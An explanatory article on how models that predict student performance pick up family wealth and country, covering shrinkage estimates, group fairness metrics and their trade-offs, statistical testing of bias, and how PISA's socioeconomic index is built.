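# Family wealth, country and bias in models that predict student performance

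## Student performance models and how they pick up family background

Student performance models are computer models that use records of students' past work to estimate what they know or predict how they will do. Online tutors use them to choose the next exercise, testing organisations use them to turn answers into scores, and schools use them to decide which students need extra help. Richer students tend to score higher than poorer ones, and students in richer countries tend to score higher than those in poorer countries. Because the models learn from past results, their estimates tend to be higher for these groups too.

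Lower estimates for poorer students are not necessarily a fault in a model, because they may accurately reflect the effects of unequal schooling. But a model may also underestimate a particular child because other children from similar homes got their exercises wrong. The same model can do both, and a change that corrects the error can also remove the accurate information.

### What goes in, what comes out, and who acts on it

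Cognitive diagnosis models estimate what a student knows from their answers to exercises. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two basic inputs: a record of which exercises each student got right, and a chart, usually made by subject experts, of the concepts each exercise requires. The output is either one number for overall ability or one for each concept, which might show a teacher that a student is strong on linear functions and weak on fractions. The models assume that ability stays constant while the student answers, which is reasonable for a single test.

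The simplest member of the family is the one-parameter model from item response theory, a branch of psychological measurement that dates from the 1950s:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the student's ability and b is the exercise's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% for a student one unit above the difficulty and 27% for a student one unit below it. Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so fitting the model means searching for the values, across all students and exercises at once, that make the recorded answers most probable. Longer versions of the formula add a number for how sharply an exercise separates strong students from weak ones, and another for the chance of a lucky guess.

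In item response theory, a human expert chooses the shape of the curve that relates proficiency to the chance of a correct answer. NeuralCD, the framework that started the current wave of neural models, instead uses a neural network to learn the shape from students' answers. It represents each student as a list of proficiencies between 0 and 1, one per concept, and gives each exercise a difficulty for each concept. The model subtracts difficulty from proficiency, keeps only the concepts that the exercise requires, and passes the result through the network. NeuralCD allows no negative weights in the network, so a higher proficiency can never lower the predicted chance of a correct answer. Without that restriction, there would be little reason to interpret the numbers as proficiency. A successor, KaNCD, also learns how concepts relate to each other, which helps when a student has answered few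 exercises on one of them.

Unlike models that assume constant ability, knowledge tracing updates its estimate as the student practises. It uses the student's past answers, in order, to predict whether the next one will be correct. A tutoring program can use the prediction to decide whether to set more exercises on a concept or move on. If the prediction is too low, the student repeats work they have already mastered, and if it's too high, they go on to material they aren't ready for.

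Early warning systems score students by their risk of failing or dropping out, typically from grades, attendance and similar school records. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, give the purpose as early detection and timely intervention. Such a system can miss a student who goes on to fail, or wrongly flag one who would have succeeded. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a review for the OECD, consider what happens when either error is more common for a disadvantaged group. If the system misses more of that group's at-risk students, many who need help won't get it. If it wrongly flags more of that group's students, they get help they didn't need, which at best wastes their time.

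*From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that a risk label can change how teaching staff and advisers treat a student and can reduce the support they offer, which helps bring about the failure the model predicted. So it's hard to say in general whether a low estimate harms a student, because that depends on whether the school responds with a tutor or with lower expectations.

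### Why wealth and country are awkward cases

A sensitive attribute is a fact about a student, such as family wealth, country, sex or race, that many people think should not affect how anyone judges the student. Some of these attributes are protected by law. Britain's Equality Act 2010, cited in Baker and Hawn's 2022 review *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, covers sex, race, disability, religion, age and national origin, among others, but not family income. The review proposes a broader test, which is whether a category describes something that a teacher or the designer of a learning system cannot change. Family income, home region and parents' education meet this test, but a habit of tricking the software into giving away answers does not, because the student chose it.

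Unlike sex, family wealth and country partly describe the support a student has had. Knowing that a student is a girl tells a teacher almost nothing about how many books she has at home or how many hours of mathematics her school provides, but her family's wealth gives some indication of the books and her country some indication of the hours. Race often falls in between, since in many places it is correlated with income and with the school a child attends. A model that ignores wealth loses some information about what a student has had a chance to learn, but one that uses it freely can base its prediction on the family rather than the student.

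Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Path-Specific Causal Reasoning for Fairness-aware Cognitive Diagnosis* that family wealth should not influence an estimate of a student's proficiency, but the quality of the learning environment may. They use data from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, and their sensitive attribute is ESCS, its index of economic, social and cultural status. They count the number of books at home, tablets, e-book readers, an internet connection and a computer for schoolwork as permitted influences because these contribute directly to what a student learns. But they chose these items partly for their strong correlation with ESCS, so a model that uses all five can still make a decent guess at the family's wealth, which weakens the distinction.

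### How the attribute gets into the estimate

Family background enters a model most directly as an input. Designers include income, region or parents' occupation in the data, and the model learns that some values go with lower results. Baker and Hawn give the example of a rule like "students in group X get five points less". Designers do this because it can improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe a cognitive diagnosis model that diagnoses students more accurately because it uses gender, age, region, school details and parents' occupation. The practice is common. Baker and Hawn cite a survey of educational data mining by Paquette and colleagues, in which roughly half of the papers that included demographic data in their analyses used at least one demographic variable to make predictions, without also using such variables to test or validate the model by group. People in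 Wisconsin and elsewhere still disagree about whether school systems should do this at all.

Removing personal background from a model's inputs helps in some cases. Renzhe Yu and colleagues (2020), also in Baker and Hawn's review, predicted undergraduates' grades. With personal background as an input, their model wrongly predicted that students from less wealthy families would do worse than others. It was fairer to these students when it used only survey answers and clickstream data (logs of what students did in the course software). A year later, the same research group predicted college dropout and found lower accuracy for campus students with high financial need, whether or not the model had protected attributes as inputs.

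One reason that deleting a sensitive attribute can fail is that other recorded facts, called proxies, carry information about it, as a postcode does about income. A designer may include a proxy without noticing. Even the list of exercises a student has attempted could be one, if each school on the platform picks its own exercises. Baker and Hawn advise discarding a biased predictor if it only stands in for the group. If it still predicts results after the analyst controls for group, they suggest keeping only the part that group membership does not explain. For home computers, that would mean recording how many more or fewer a family has than is usual for its income.

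A model can also pick up family wealth from data that include neither income nor a proxy for it. A neural cognitive diagnosis model typically starts each student as an arbitrary list of numbers attached to an ID, and training adjusts the list until the predicted answers match the real ones. Students who get more right end up with higher numbers. In the PISA data that Zhang and colleagues used, students from poor families answered 47% of exercises correctly and students from wealthy families answered 64%. The lists for wealthy students therefore end up higher on average, and a second program given only the lists could guess family wealth better than chance.

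Zhang and colleagues go further, writing that the models infer sensitive attributes from the answer logs and abuse them to improve accuracy. As evidence, they compare predictions by group. KaNCD, which had no wealth data among its inputs, predicted 48% correct answers for poor students and 66% for wealthy ones. That doesn't quite support the charge. The gap in the students' actual answers was 17 points, and any model that predicts answers well will reproduce most of it, as would a simple count of the answers. KaNCD's gap was slightly wider than the real one, and the basic NeuralCD model's was slightly narrower. A case where two students gave the same answers and the model rated the poorer one lower would support the charge.

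### Two students with identical answers

There is a respectable statistical reason for a model to do exactly that, and it is much older than machine learning. A test score is partly luck. The questions may happen to suit a student, or the student may have a bad morning. In the 1940s the American statistician Truman Kelley gave a formula that corrects for luck by pulling each score toward an average. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, state it for scores that are proportions of correct answers, with the mean of all examinees as the average. If the analyst uses the mean of the student's own group instead, it becomes:

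estimate = r × own score + (1 − r) × group mean

Here r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between students. The estimate equals the student's own score when r = 1, because luck plays no part, and the group mean when r = 0, because the score is pure noise.

Suppose two students give the same answers on a test with r = 0.8 and both score 0.60. One belongs to a wealthy group with a mean of 0.64 and the other to a poor group with a mean of 0.47, roughly the PISA figures above. The wealthy student's estimated score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.608, and the poor student's is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.574.

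The adjusted estimate is lower because poor students average 0.47, so more of them have a true proficiency a little below 0.60 than a little above it. A score of 0.60 is therefore more often due to good luck than bad. If the formula's assumptions hold, the average true proficiency of poor students who scored 0.60 is 0.574. Across all students, the adjusted estimates have a mean squared error 20% lower than that of the raw scores.

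Over many repeated tests, a poor student whose true proficiency is 0.60 will get estimates that average 0.574, while an equally able student from the wealthy group will average 0.608. The difference comes entirely from other people's results. At those estimates, a school that admits students to an advanced class at 0.59 would accept the wealthy student and reject the poor one, even if their test papers were identical. If the school offered extra tutoring below 0.59, the poor student would get it. The estimates are right on average for everyone with the same score but wrong on average for everyone with the same ability, and formal measures of fairness differ in which of these averages they require to be correct.

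Suppose the two groups are equally large and true proficiency has a standard deviation of 0.14 within each. Pulling every score toward the overall mean of 0.555, with the reliability recalculated for the combined population, gives both students 0.593 and cuts the mean squared error by about 15%. Pulling scores toward separate group means cuts it by 20%. In this example, most of the gain comes from correcting for luck, and only the last five percentage points require knowing the student's family background.

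When a neural network has family wealth as an input, training it to minimise average error pushes it toward the same kind of weighting as Kelley's formula, because that weighting lowers the error. This happens even though the formula is not in the network's code.

The pull toward the group grows as students answer fewer questions. A standard result in test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, links reliability to test length. If a test of 48 questions has a reliability of 0.8, the formula gives r = n / (n + 12) for a similar test of n questions. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) adds the caution that a relation of this kind holds for a correlation taken over all the forms that a test maker could draw from a pool of questions, and that any single form may be more or less reliable. As a guide to the trend it's good enough. For the same two students, each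 with 0.60 correct:

| Questions answered | Reliability | Wealthy student's estimate | Poor student's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.8 | 0.608 | 0.574 | 0.034 |
| 18 | 0.6 | 0.616 | 0.548 | 0.068 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.535 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.496 | 0.136 |
| none | 0 | 0.640 | 0.470 | 0.170 |

In the last row, the model can base its prediction only on the student's group. This is not unusual. Wang and colleagues note that learners on online platforms often practise irregularly and stick to exercises they're already good at, and that a new course starts with no learner data at all. Early warning systems have a milder form of this problem, because the earlier the warning, the less work the student has done.

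### How little anyone has checked

Research on bias in educational models has mostly looked at race and gender. In their 2022 review, Baker and Hawn found three studies that compared a model's performance across levels of socioeconomic status and five that compared it across students in different countries. Almost all the studies they reviewed, whichever group they examined, had authors working in the United States. One of the three on socioeconomic status, by Yudelson and colleagues (2014), trained models on schools with many low-income students and tested them on other schools, then did the reverse. The models trained on schools with many low-income students did worse when tested on the other schools than the reverse, but the differences were small.

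The later OECD review by Baker and colleagues identifies five studies of socioeconomic status, all from the United States. Four found that models work less well for poorer students, and the fifth, on automated essay scoring, found no difference. In contrast, a study from Chile found that a model of university dropout was more accurate for students from public schools than for those from private ones. There are too few American studies to show how large the problem is or in which kinds of model it is worst.

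Researchers often lack data on students' family background. Baker and colleagues describe a common arrangement in the United States in which researchers need parents' consent only if they collect demographic data. Skipping that data is easier, but nobody can then check the resulting model for bias by income. Missing data also makes bias harder to correct because many fairness methods, as Yu and colleagues observe, rely on sensitive attributes that may be incomplete or unavailable.

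*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested for income, among other attributes, by giving language models student profiles from India and the United States. These models wrote explanations for students rather than estimating what they knew. Income produced 34 statistically significant differences in how complex the explanations were, more than any other attribute tested, including caste, race and gender, and it had an effect in every model.

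## How bias is measured across groups of students

To check a model for bias by wealth, an analyst compares its predictions with students' actual results, separately for richer and poorer students. Baker and Hawn call a model biased when it performs substantially better or worse for one group than for another. Their definition doesn't specify how to measure performance, and a model can look fair on one measure but not another.

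A hypothetical tutoring program predicts whether each answer will be correct, for 1,000 answers from a richer group of students and 1,000 from a poorer one. A false alarm is a correct answer that the program predicted would be wrong, and a miss is a wrong answer that it predicted would be correct.

| | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and predicted correct | 544 | 329 |
| Correct, but predicted wrong (false alarm) | 96 | 141 |
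| Wrong, but predicted correct (miss) | 162 | 106 |
| Wrong, and predicted wrong | 198 | 424 |

The base rate, the share of answers that are actually correct, is 64% in the richer group and 47% in the poorer one. The model's accuracy is similar for both groups, at 74.2% for the richer and 75.3% for the poorer. So is its precision, the share of its "correct" predictions that turn out right, at 77.1% and 75.6%. But the model wrongly predicted failure for 30% of the poorer group's correct answers (141 of 470), compared with 15% of the richer group's (96 of 640). A vendor who reported only accuracy and precision would leave out this difference.

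### Comparing yes-or-no predictions

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means the student succeeds, Ŷ = 1 means the model predicts success, and the vertical bar means "among".

Statistical parity holds when the model predicts success at the same rate in every group, whatever the base rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | richer) = P(Ŷ = 1 | poorer)

A school might check this if it wanted each group to get the same share of places in an advanced class, for example. The invented model predicts that the richer group will answer 70.6% of questions correctly and the poorer group 43.5%. That 27-point gap is 10 points wider than the real one.

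*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to statistical parity that Dwork and colleagues had raised. First, a college could satisfy parity by admitting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it admitted the same percentage of each. Second, when the groups' base rates differ, even a perfect model violates parity. A perfect version of the invented model would predict the true rates, 64% and 47%. It would also fail the looser "80% rule" from the legal literature, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, because 47 is 73% of 64.

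Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, point out that women drop out of online data science courses at higher rates than men. A model that satisfied statistical parity would predict dropout for equal proportions of women and men, so it would direct too little help to women. Statistical parity makes more sense for admissions or hiring, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions.

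Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares only the students who succeed:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, richer) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, poorer)

A school can check whether a model identifies students who can do the work equally often in each group by comparing the share of each group's correct answers that it predicts. For example, a hypothetical model might correctly predict 85% of the richer group's correct answers and 70% of the poorer group's.

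Equalized odds adds the same condition for students who fail:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, richer) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, poorer)

Equalized odds requires a model to wrongly predict success and wrongly predict failure at the same rates in each group. The invented model predicted success for 45% of the richer group's wrong answers but only 20% of the poorer group's. It also predicted failure for a larger share of the poorer group's correct answers, so both kinds of mistake favour the richer group. A perfect model always meets equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not always statistical parity.

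### Comparing scores

Most models produce a probability, and somebody then picks a cutoff that turns it into a yes or a no. Calibration concerns the probability itself. For every score s, it requires:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, richer) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, poorer) = s

A school would check calibration to find out whether a predicted 70% chance of a correct answer means the same thing for a poor child as for a rich one. The invented model has only two outputs, "correct" and "wrong". When it predicted "correct", it was right at similar rates for the richer group (77.1%) and the poorer group (75.6%). When it predicted "wrong", 32.7% of the richer group's answers and 25.0% of the poorer group's were actually correct, so its predictions of failure are somewhat less reliable for richer students.

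The AUC for a group is the chance that the model scores a random success above a random failure from the same group:

AUC = P(score of a success > score of a failure | group)

A school can use AUC to see how well the model ranks the students within each group. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. The invented model's AUC is 0.70 for the richer group and 0.75 for the poorer one, so on this measure it works better for the poorer students, even though it rejects their correct answers twice as often.

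AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is a weak test for the error that most concerns poorer students, which is underestimating their chance of success. If a developer halved every poorer student's predicted chance of success, the order within the group would not change, and neither would the group's AUC. A low AUC can also harm a group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. If a school gives tutoring to the 20 students with the highest risk, such a group will probably get too few of the places.

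Gardner and colleagues introduced ABROCA because a difference in AUC can hide differences at particular cutoffs. It uses the ROC curve, which shows what happens as the cutoff moves. The horizontal axis is the share of failures that the model predicts will succeed, and the vertical axis is the share of successes that it predicts will succeed. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC(richer) − ROC(poorer)| dt

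where t runs along the horizontal axis. In the invented example, the richer group's curve passes through the point (0.45, 0.85) and the poorer group's through (0.20, 0.70). Straight lines join each point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the curves cross at about 0.41. To the left of the crossing, the poorer group's curve is higher and the area between them is 0.0665. To the right, the richer group's is higher and the area is 0.0165. The AUC gap is the difference between the two areas, 0.05, while ABROCA is their sum, 0.083. A school might use it to learn whether the model separates successes from failures differently in the two groups at any cutoff the staff might later choose. It shares the weakness of AUC, since halving every poorer student's score would leave both curves where they are.

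Gardner and colleagues tried ABROCA on five models that predicted dropout from 44 online courses, comparing men and women. The model with the lowest average ABROCA, 0.018, had an AUC of 0.558, barely better than guessing. The most accurate model had an AUC of 0.715 and an average ABROCA of 0.028. A low ABROCA may therefore only mean that a model predicts equally poorly for everyone.

### Why a model can't satisfy every measure

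The conflict between these measures became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. The company that made the score replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and that equal reliability made the gap the journalists found nearly unavoidable because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

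Her argument rests on an identity that follows from counting the four cells of a table like the one above. With success as the positive outcome and p as the base rate, it says:

share of failures predicted to succeed = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of successes predicted to succeed

For the richer group in the example, this gives 1.78 × 0.298 × 0.85 = 0.45, and for the poorer group 0.887 × 0.322 × 0.70 = 0.20. If a developer improved the model until both groups had a precision of 77.1% and the model recognised 85% of correct answers in both, only the first factor, which depends entirely on the base rates, would differ. The model would then predict success for 45% of the richer group's wrong answers and 22% of the poorer group's. So with these base rates, the model can satisfy equal precision and equal opportunity together, but not equalized odds as well. Raising the poorer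 group's 22% to 45% would lower its precision to 63%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among those who succeed, and the same average score in both groups among those who fail.

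The proof needs only a little algebra. Let a be the average score of students who succeed and b the average score of those who fail. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, so b = p × (1 − a)/(1 − p)

If students who succeed have an average score of 0.75 in both groups, those who fail must average 0.44 in the richer group and 0.22 in the poorer one. Both averages can be the same across the two groups only if the groups have equal success rates or if prediction is perfect, with every student who succeeds scoring 1 and every student who fails scoring 0.

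The theorem applies to any scores, including a teacher's own estimates of each child's chances. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The conflict shrinks as prediction improves. If the average score for students who succeed were 0.95 instead of 0.75, the averages for those who fail would be 0.09 and 0.04 in the two groups, a gap of about 4 points instead of 22. The conflict is therefore worst when the model has little information about each student, as in a new course or an early warning.

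### When a flag brings help and when it closes a door

Suppose a school lets students skip ahead only if the model predicts success. A false alarm then holds back a student who was ready, which happens to 30% of ready students in the poorer group and 15% in the richer group. Chouldechova calculates the harm from this kind of penalty as the size of the penalty times the difference in error rates. If each false alarm adds five hours of unnecessary practice, ready students lose an average of 1.5 hours in the poorer group and 0.75 hours in the richer one. Equal opportunity is the natural measure to check here, because the extra practice falls on students who don't need it.

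If the flag instead brings a human tutor, the more harmful mistake is failing to flag a student who needs help. The same model misses 45% of the students who fail in the richer group and only 20% in the poorer group, so they get no tutor. A critic who called the model biased against poor students in the first school would have to call it biased against richer students in the second, although its predictions are identical.

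Calibration matters most when help is scarce. If a school has ten tutoring places and the scores are not calibrated, two students from different backgrounds with the same score may have quite different chances of failing, which gives staff a reason to treat them differently. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up equal precision across groups, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group. Hardt and colleagues show how to choose such cutoffs after training, without changing the model, though equalized odds may also require randomising some decisions. The school would have to know each student's group to apply the cutoffs. Gardner and colleagues note that people commonly reject separate cutoffs as discriminatory, since two students with the same score would be treated differently because of their families' income.

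A school cannot use any of these measures to find out why the base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues call the measures "oblivious" because they use only the group, the prediction and the outcome, and prove that situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical figures. A 17-point gap caused by poor teaching would produce the same table as one caused by badly worded exercises.

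The recorded outcome may also be wrong. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model that predicts school violence from records in which staff wrote up the same behaviour for students of one race but not another. Such a model could satisfy equalized odds on those records and still be badly unfair.

### Telling a real gap from chance

All of these figures vary from sample to sample. Chance differences in AUC can favour either group, so they average out to zero over many samples. But ABROCA counts every gap between the curves as positive, so if the true curves are identical, chance can only raise it above zero.

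Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured this effect by simulating models that were equally accurate for two groups, with an AUC of 0.8 for each and a true ABROCA of zero. With 100 test cases, the median ABROCA was 0.08, about the same as in the invented example. It was 0.04 with 500 cases and 0.03 with 1,000. At 100 cases, the range that held 95% of the results started at 0.03, so a researcher who saw only that range would wrongly conclude that the model was biased.

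Unequal group sizes and rare outcomes increase this inflation. If a test set has 1,000 students, 10% of them poor, and 10% of the poor students drop out, the poorer group's ROC curve depends on only ten dropouts. Borchers and Baker also found that the inflation is largest when the two AUCs are close. This is a problem because ABROCA is mainly used to find differences that don't show up in the AUCs.

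A permutation test shows how large ABROCA would be if group made no difference. In the procedure described in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025), the analyst computes ABROCA for the real groups, then shuffles the group labels at random and recomputes it many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled results that exceed the real one. If only 1% do, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real result.

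The test often misses real bias in samples of the size that education researchers use. In Borchers's simulations with 1,000 test cases, it reached the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 cases. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, the chance of detecting even a 0.1 difference was still low with 2,000 cases. Finding no significant bias in a few hundred students is therefore only weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

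A bootstrap interval gives a range of plausible sizes for the gap between groups. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so some students may appear twice and others not at all, and then recalculates the gap. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps forms the interval. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, used this method on a model that predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. The AUC was 0.032 higher for women than for men, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. For gaps between two proportions, they used a formula called Newcombe's method instead of resampling. The model missed 68% of the women who dropped out and 62% of the men, and the interval for that gap ran from −3 to 15 points. These results are consistent with the model missing equal shares of both groups or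 a much larger share of the women.

Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values because readers often take a large p-value as proof of fairness. Intervals suit differences that can be positive or negative, but they work less well for ABROCA, whose bootstrap interval can't extend below zero and tends to sit too high when the true value is small. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an audit of tutoring models, therefore uses permutation tests to decide whether an ABROCA is significant.

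Their audit also resamples and shuffles whole students instead of single answers. In the invented example, if every answer is independent, a standard 95% interval for the 15-point gap in false alarms runs from 10 to 20 points. But 1,000 answers might come from only 20 students, so one child's bad week could affect 50 of them. With a tenth as many independent answers, the interval would run from about −1 to 31 points.

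### Groups defined by two attributes

A model can treat rich and poor students alike on average, and girls and boys alike on average, and still fail poor girls. Suppose each of four groups gives 100 correct answers, and the model recognises these shares of them:

| | Girls | Boys | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Poorer | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Both | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The model meets the equal opportunity criterion when students are grouped by wealth alone or by sex alone. But it predicts a wrong answer for 40% of the questions that poorer girls get right, compared with 10% for poorer boys.

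*Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, by Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues, proposes the Residual Fairness Gap for combined groups, such as poorer girls. The gap is the model's performance for the combined group minus the average of its performance for each attribute alone. With scores of 60 for poorer girls, 75 for girls and 75 for poorer students, the gap is 60 − (75 + 75)/2 = −15 points. A negative gap is meant to indicate a compounded disadvantage.

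The formula is questionable when both attributes carry a disadvantage. If the overall figure were 75% and the figures for poorer students and for girls were both 65%, adding the two 10-point disadvantages would give 55% for poorer girls. A model that scored 60% for them would do better than that, but its Residual Fairness Gap would be −5.

Deho and colleagues applied their measure to models that predicted test anxiety from a survey of 672 people. They found a compounded advantage for non-white migrants and mixed results for white women. But only 107 participants were migrants, and the researchers tested the models on a fifth of the sample, which would have included about 21 migrants of any race. With so few, the result for non-white migrants justifies little more than collecting more data.

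The usual obstacle to checking combined groups is that they contain too few students. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier audit with 831 white students, 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students and four Native American students. They also simulated a model with identical error rates for everyone. When one group had ten members out of 1,000, the apparent gap in one of those rates ranged from −12 to +19 points in the middle 90% of runs. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions to get larger groups. Choi and colleagues agree that larger groups are the best remedy, but warn that collecting more data about marginalised students can reduce their privacy and expose them to more surveillance.

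## Why richer students score higher

PISA tests 15-year-olds and asks them about their homes, so it is the usual source for measuring how closely scores follow family background. The 2025 round was the largest yet. It covered more than 760,000 students, representing about 33 million, in 91 countries and economies, according to OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann (2026) in *International launch of PISA 2025*.

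The OECD sorts each country's students into four equal groups by ESCS, its index of family background. On average across OECD countries, the top quarter scored 85 points more in science than the bottom quarter, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The gap was 77 points in reading and 83 in mathematics. In the bottom quarter, 37% of students scored below the science baseline, compared with 12% in the top quarter.

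Cormann equated the 85 points with about four years of learning, because 15-year-olds gain roughly 20 points a year. The OECD report advises against this kind of conversion. It estimates that students gain 14 points a year in science in the United States and 28 in Scotland, so the same gap would equal about six years of learning in the United States and three in Scotland.

The spread of scores gives a more consistent measure of the gap. PISA science scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points within a typical OECD country, so the gap between the top and bottom quarters is about 0.85 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student from the bottom quarter will outscore a random student from the top quarter about one time in four.

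On average, ESCS accounts for 12% of the variation in science scores within a country. That is a lot for one fact about a student's home, but ESCS is a poor basis for judging an individual student. Guessing the national average for every student would give a typical error of about 100 points, and using each student's ESCS as well would reduce that to about 94.

Countries differ by more than this. Mean science scores range from 317 in Rwanda to 597 in the group of Chinese provinces and cities that took part. Australia averaged 509 and Brazil 409. These averages leave out 15-year-olds who are not in school or are still in grade 6 or below. PISA covers at least 90% of the age group in 34 countries and economies, but only 43% in Cambodia and 32% in Rwanda. Children from poor households are more likely to be left out, so the true gaps between countries are probably wider.

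### What ESCS measures

Avvisati, in *The measure of socio-economic status in PISA*, calls ESCS probably the most used variable in PISA research after the scores themselves. It doesn't contain family income, which PISA generally doesn't observe. The OECD builds it from students' answers about their parents' education, their parents' occupations and the things they have at home. It puts each part on a common scale and gives them equal weight:

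ESCS ≈ (education + occupation + possessions) / 3

An ESCS of zero is roughly the average for students in OECD countries, and one unit is a standard deviation. A one-unit rise is associated with scoring 36 points higher in science. Students from quite different homes can have the same ESCS. For example, a student with 1 for education, 1 for occupation and −0.5 for possessions has an ESCS of 0.5, and so does a student with −0.5, 0 and 2. If a student left one part blank in PISA 2022, the OECD filled it in with a prediction from a regression plus a random amount, so the sensitive attribute is partly a guess for some students.

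The list of possessions changes between rounds. In 2022, PISA asked about several kinds of books, such as classic literature and technical reference books. In 2025, PISA dropped these questions, and each country chose some new ones. The options in the American version, *PISA 2025 Main Study Questionnaires* (2025), included drinkable tap water, a garage, a swimming pool and domestic workers.

By PISA's published index of advantage, the richest quarter of students lost 14 points in mathematics between 2022 and 2025, while the poorest quarter barely moved. The OECD treated this as a new phenomenon. Colomer, Cobreros and Correig (2026) argue in *Llibres o piscina* ("books or a swimming pool") that the two rounds define advantage differently. They rebuilt the index using only the possessions that both rounds asked about. According to Pedro's (2026) summary of their result, *One of the most striking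 conclusions from PISA 2025 may be wrong*, the gap in mathematics narrowed by 11.2 points on the published index but widened by 1.6 on the rebuilt one. Although the two indices correlate at 0.971, about a third of students in the 2022 data moved to a different quarter for home possessions when the researchers swapped one set of items for the other.

The OECD has accepted that different approaches can give different results and urged caution, according to Europa Press' *OCDE reconoce que diferentes enfoques al evaluar a alumnos ricos y pobres* (2026). The items dropped from the index had an average correlation of 0.201 with mathematics scores, compared with 0.052 for the new ones, so an index with more items about books would probably show a gap larger than 85 points.

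Zhang and colleagues want to remove ESCS from a model but keep the number of books at home. The OECD uses the number of books to calculate ESCS, so any developer who does this leaves some of the same information in the model.

### Three links that people call spurious

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap in PISA answers mainly to support, because richer students have more books, more access to computers and better training. They also call the connection a model learns between wealth and performance a "spurious correlation". In statistics, the phrase usually describes two things that rise together although neither affects the other, like ice cream sales and drownings in hot weather. If wealth buys books and lessons that build skill, its correlation with skill isn't spurious in that sense.

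The complaint makes more sense once the routes from a family's wealth to a model's estimate are separated.

Unequal support is the longest route from wealth to a higher score. Wealth pays for books, lessons and a place at a better-resourced school. These raise the student's skill, so the student answers more questions correctly and the model raises its estimate. The higher estimate reflects a real gain in skill.

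On an unfair question, wealth affects students' answers even when their skill is the same. Suppose a question on percentages is about a ski pass, and students who have never skied lose time working out what it is. Two students who are equally good at percentages then have different chances of answering correctly. Testing specialists call this differential item functioning, or DIF. The model counts this effect of wealth as a difference in proficiency.

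Kelley's formula moves a student's estimated score toward the average for students from similar homes, so the estimate does not depend only on the student's own answers.

| Link | Does the student's skill differ? | Error in predicting the next answer | Error in the estimate of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal support | Yes | None | None |
| Unfair questions | No | None, as long as the questions stay the same | Too low for students the questions disadvantage |
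| Judging by the group | No | None on average among students with the same answers, but too low for able students in the poorer group | Same pattern |

Unfair questions are the hardest of these to catch by checking predictions, because a tutor trained on them correctly predicts that poorer students will get them wrong. A developer needs outside evidence, such as results on different questions.

The remedy also depends on why richer students score higher. If the questions are unfair to poorer students, raising those students' estimates corrects a mistake. If the gap comes from unequal support, raising the estimates makes the tutor move students on from fractions before they have mastered them.

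### Evidence that support builds skill

PISA alone can't establish that better support causes higher scores. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* points out that the test doesn't follow pupils over time or isolate the effects of particular schools or policies. But the link between scores and family background varies widely between countries. ESCS accounts for at least 20% of the variation in science scores in Luxembourg, Romania and the Slovak Republic, among others, and for less than 10% in Canada, Estonia, Japan and Korea, which all score above the OECD average. This suggests that the link isn't a fixed fact about rich and poor families, though part of the difference may come from ESCS measuring family background better in some countries than in others.

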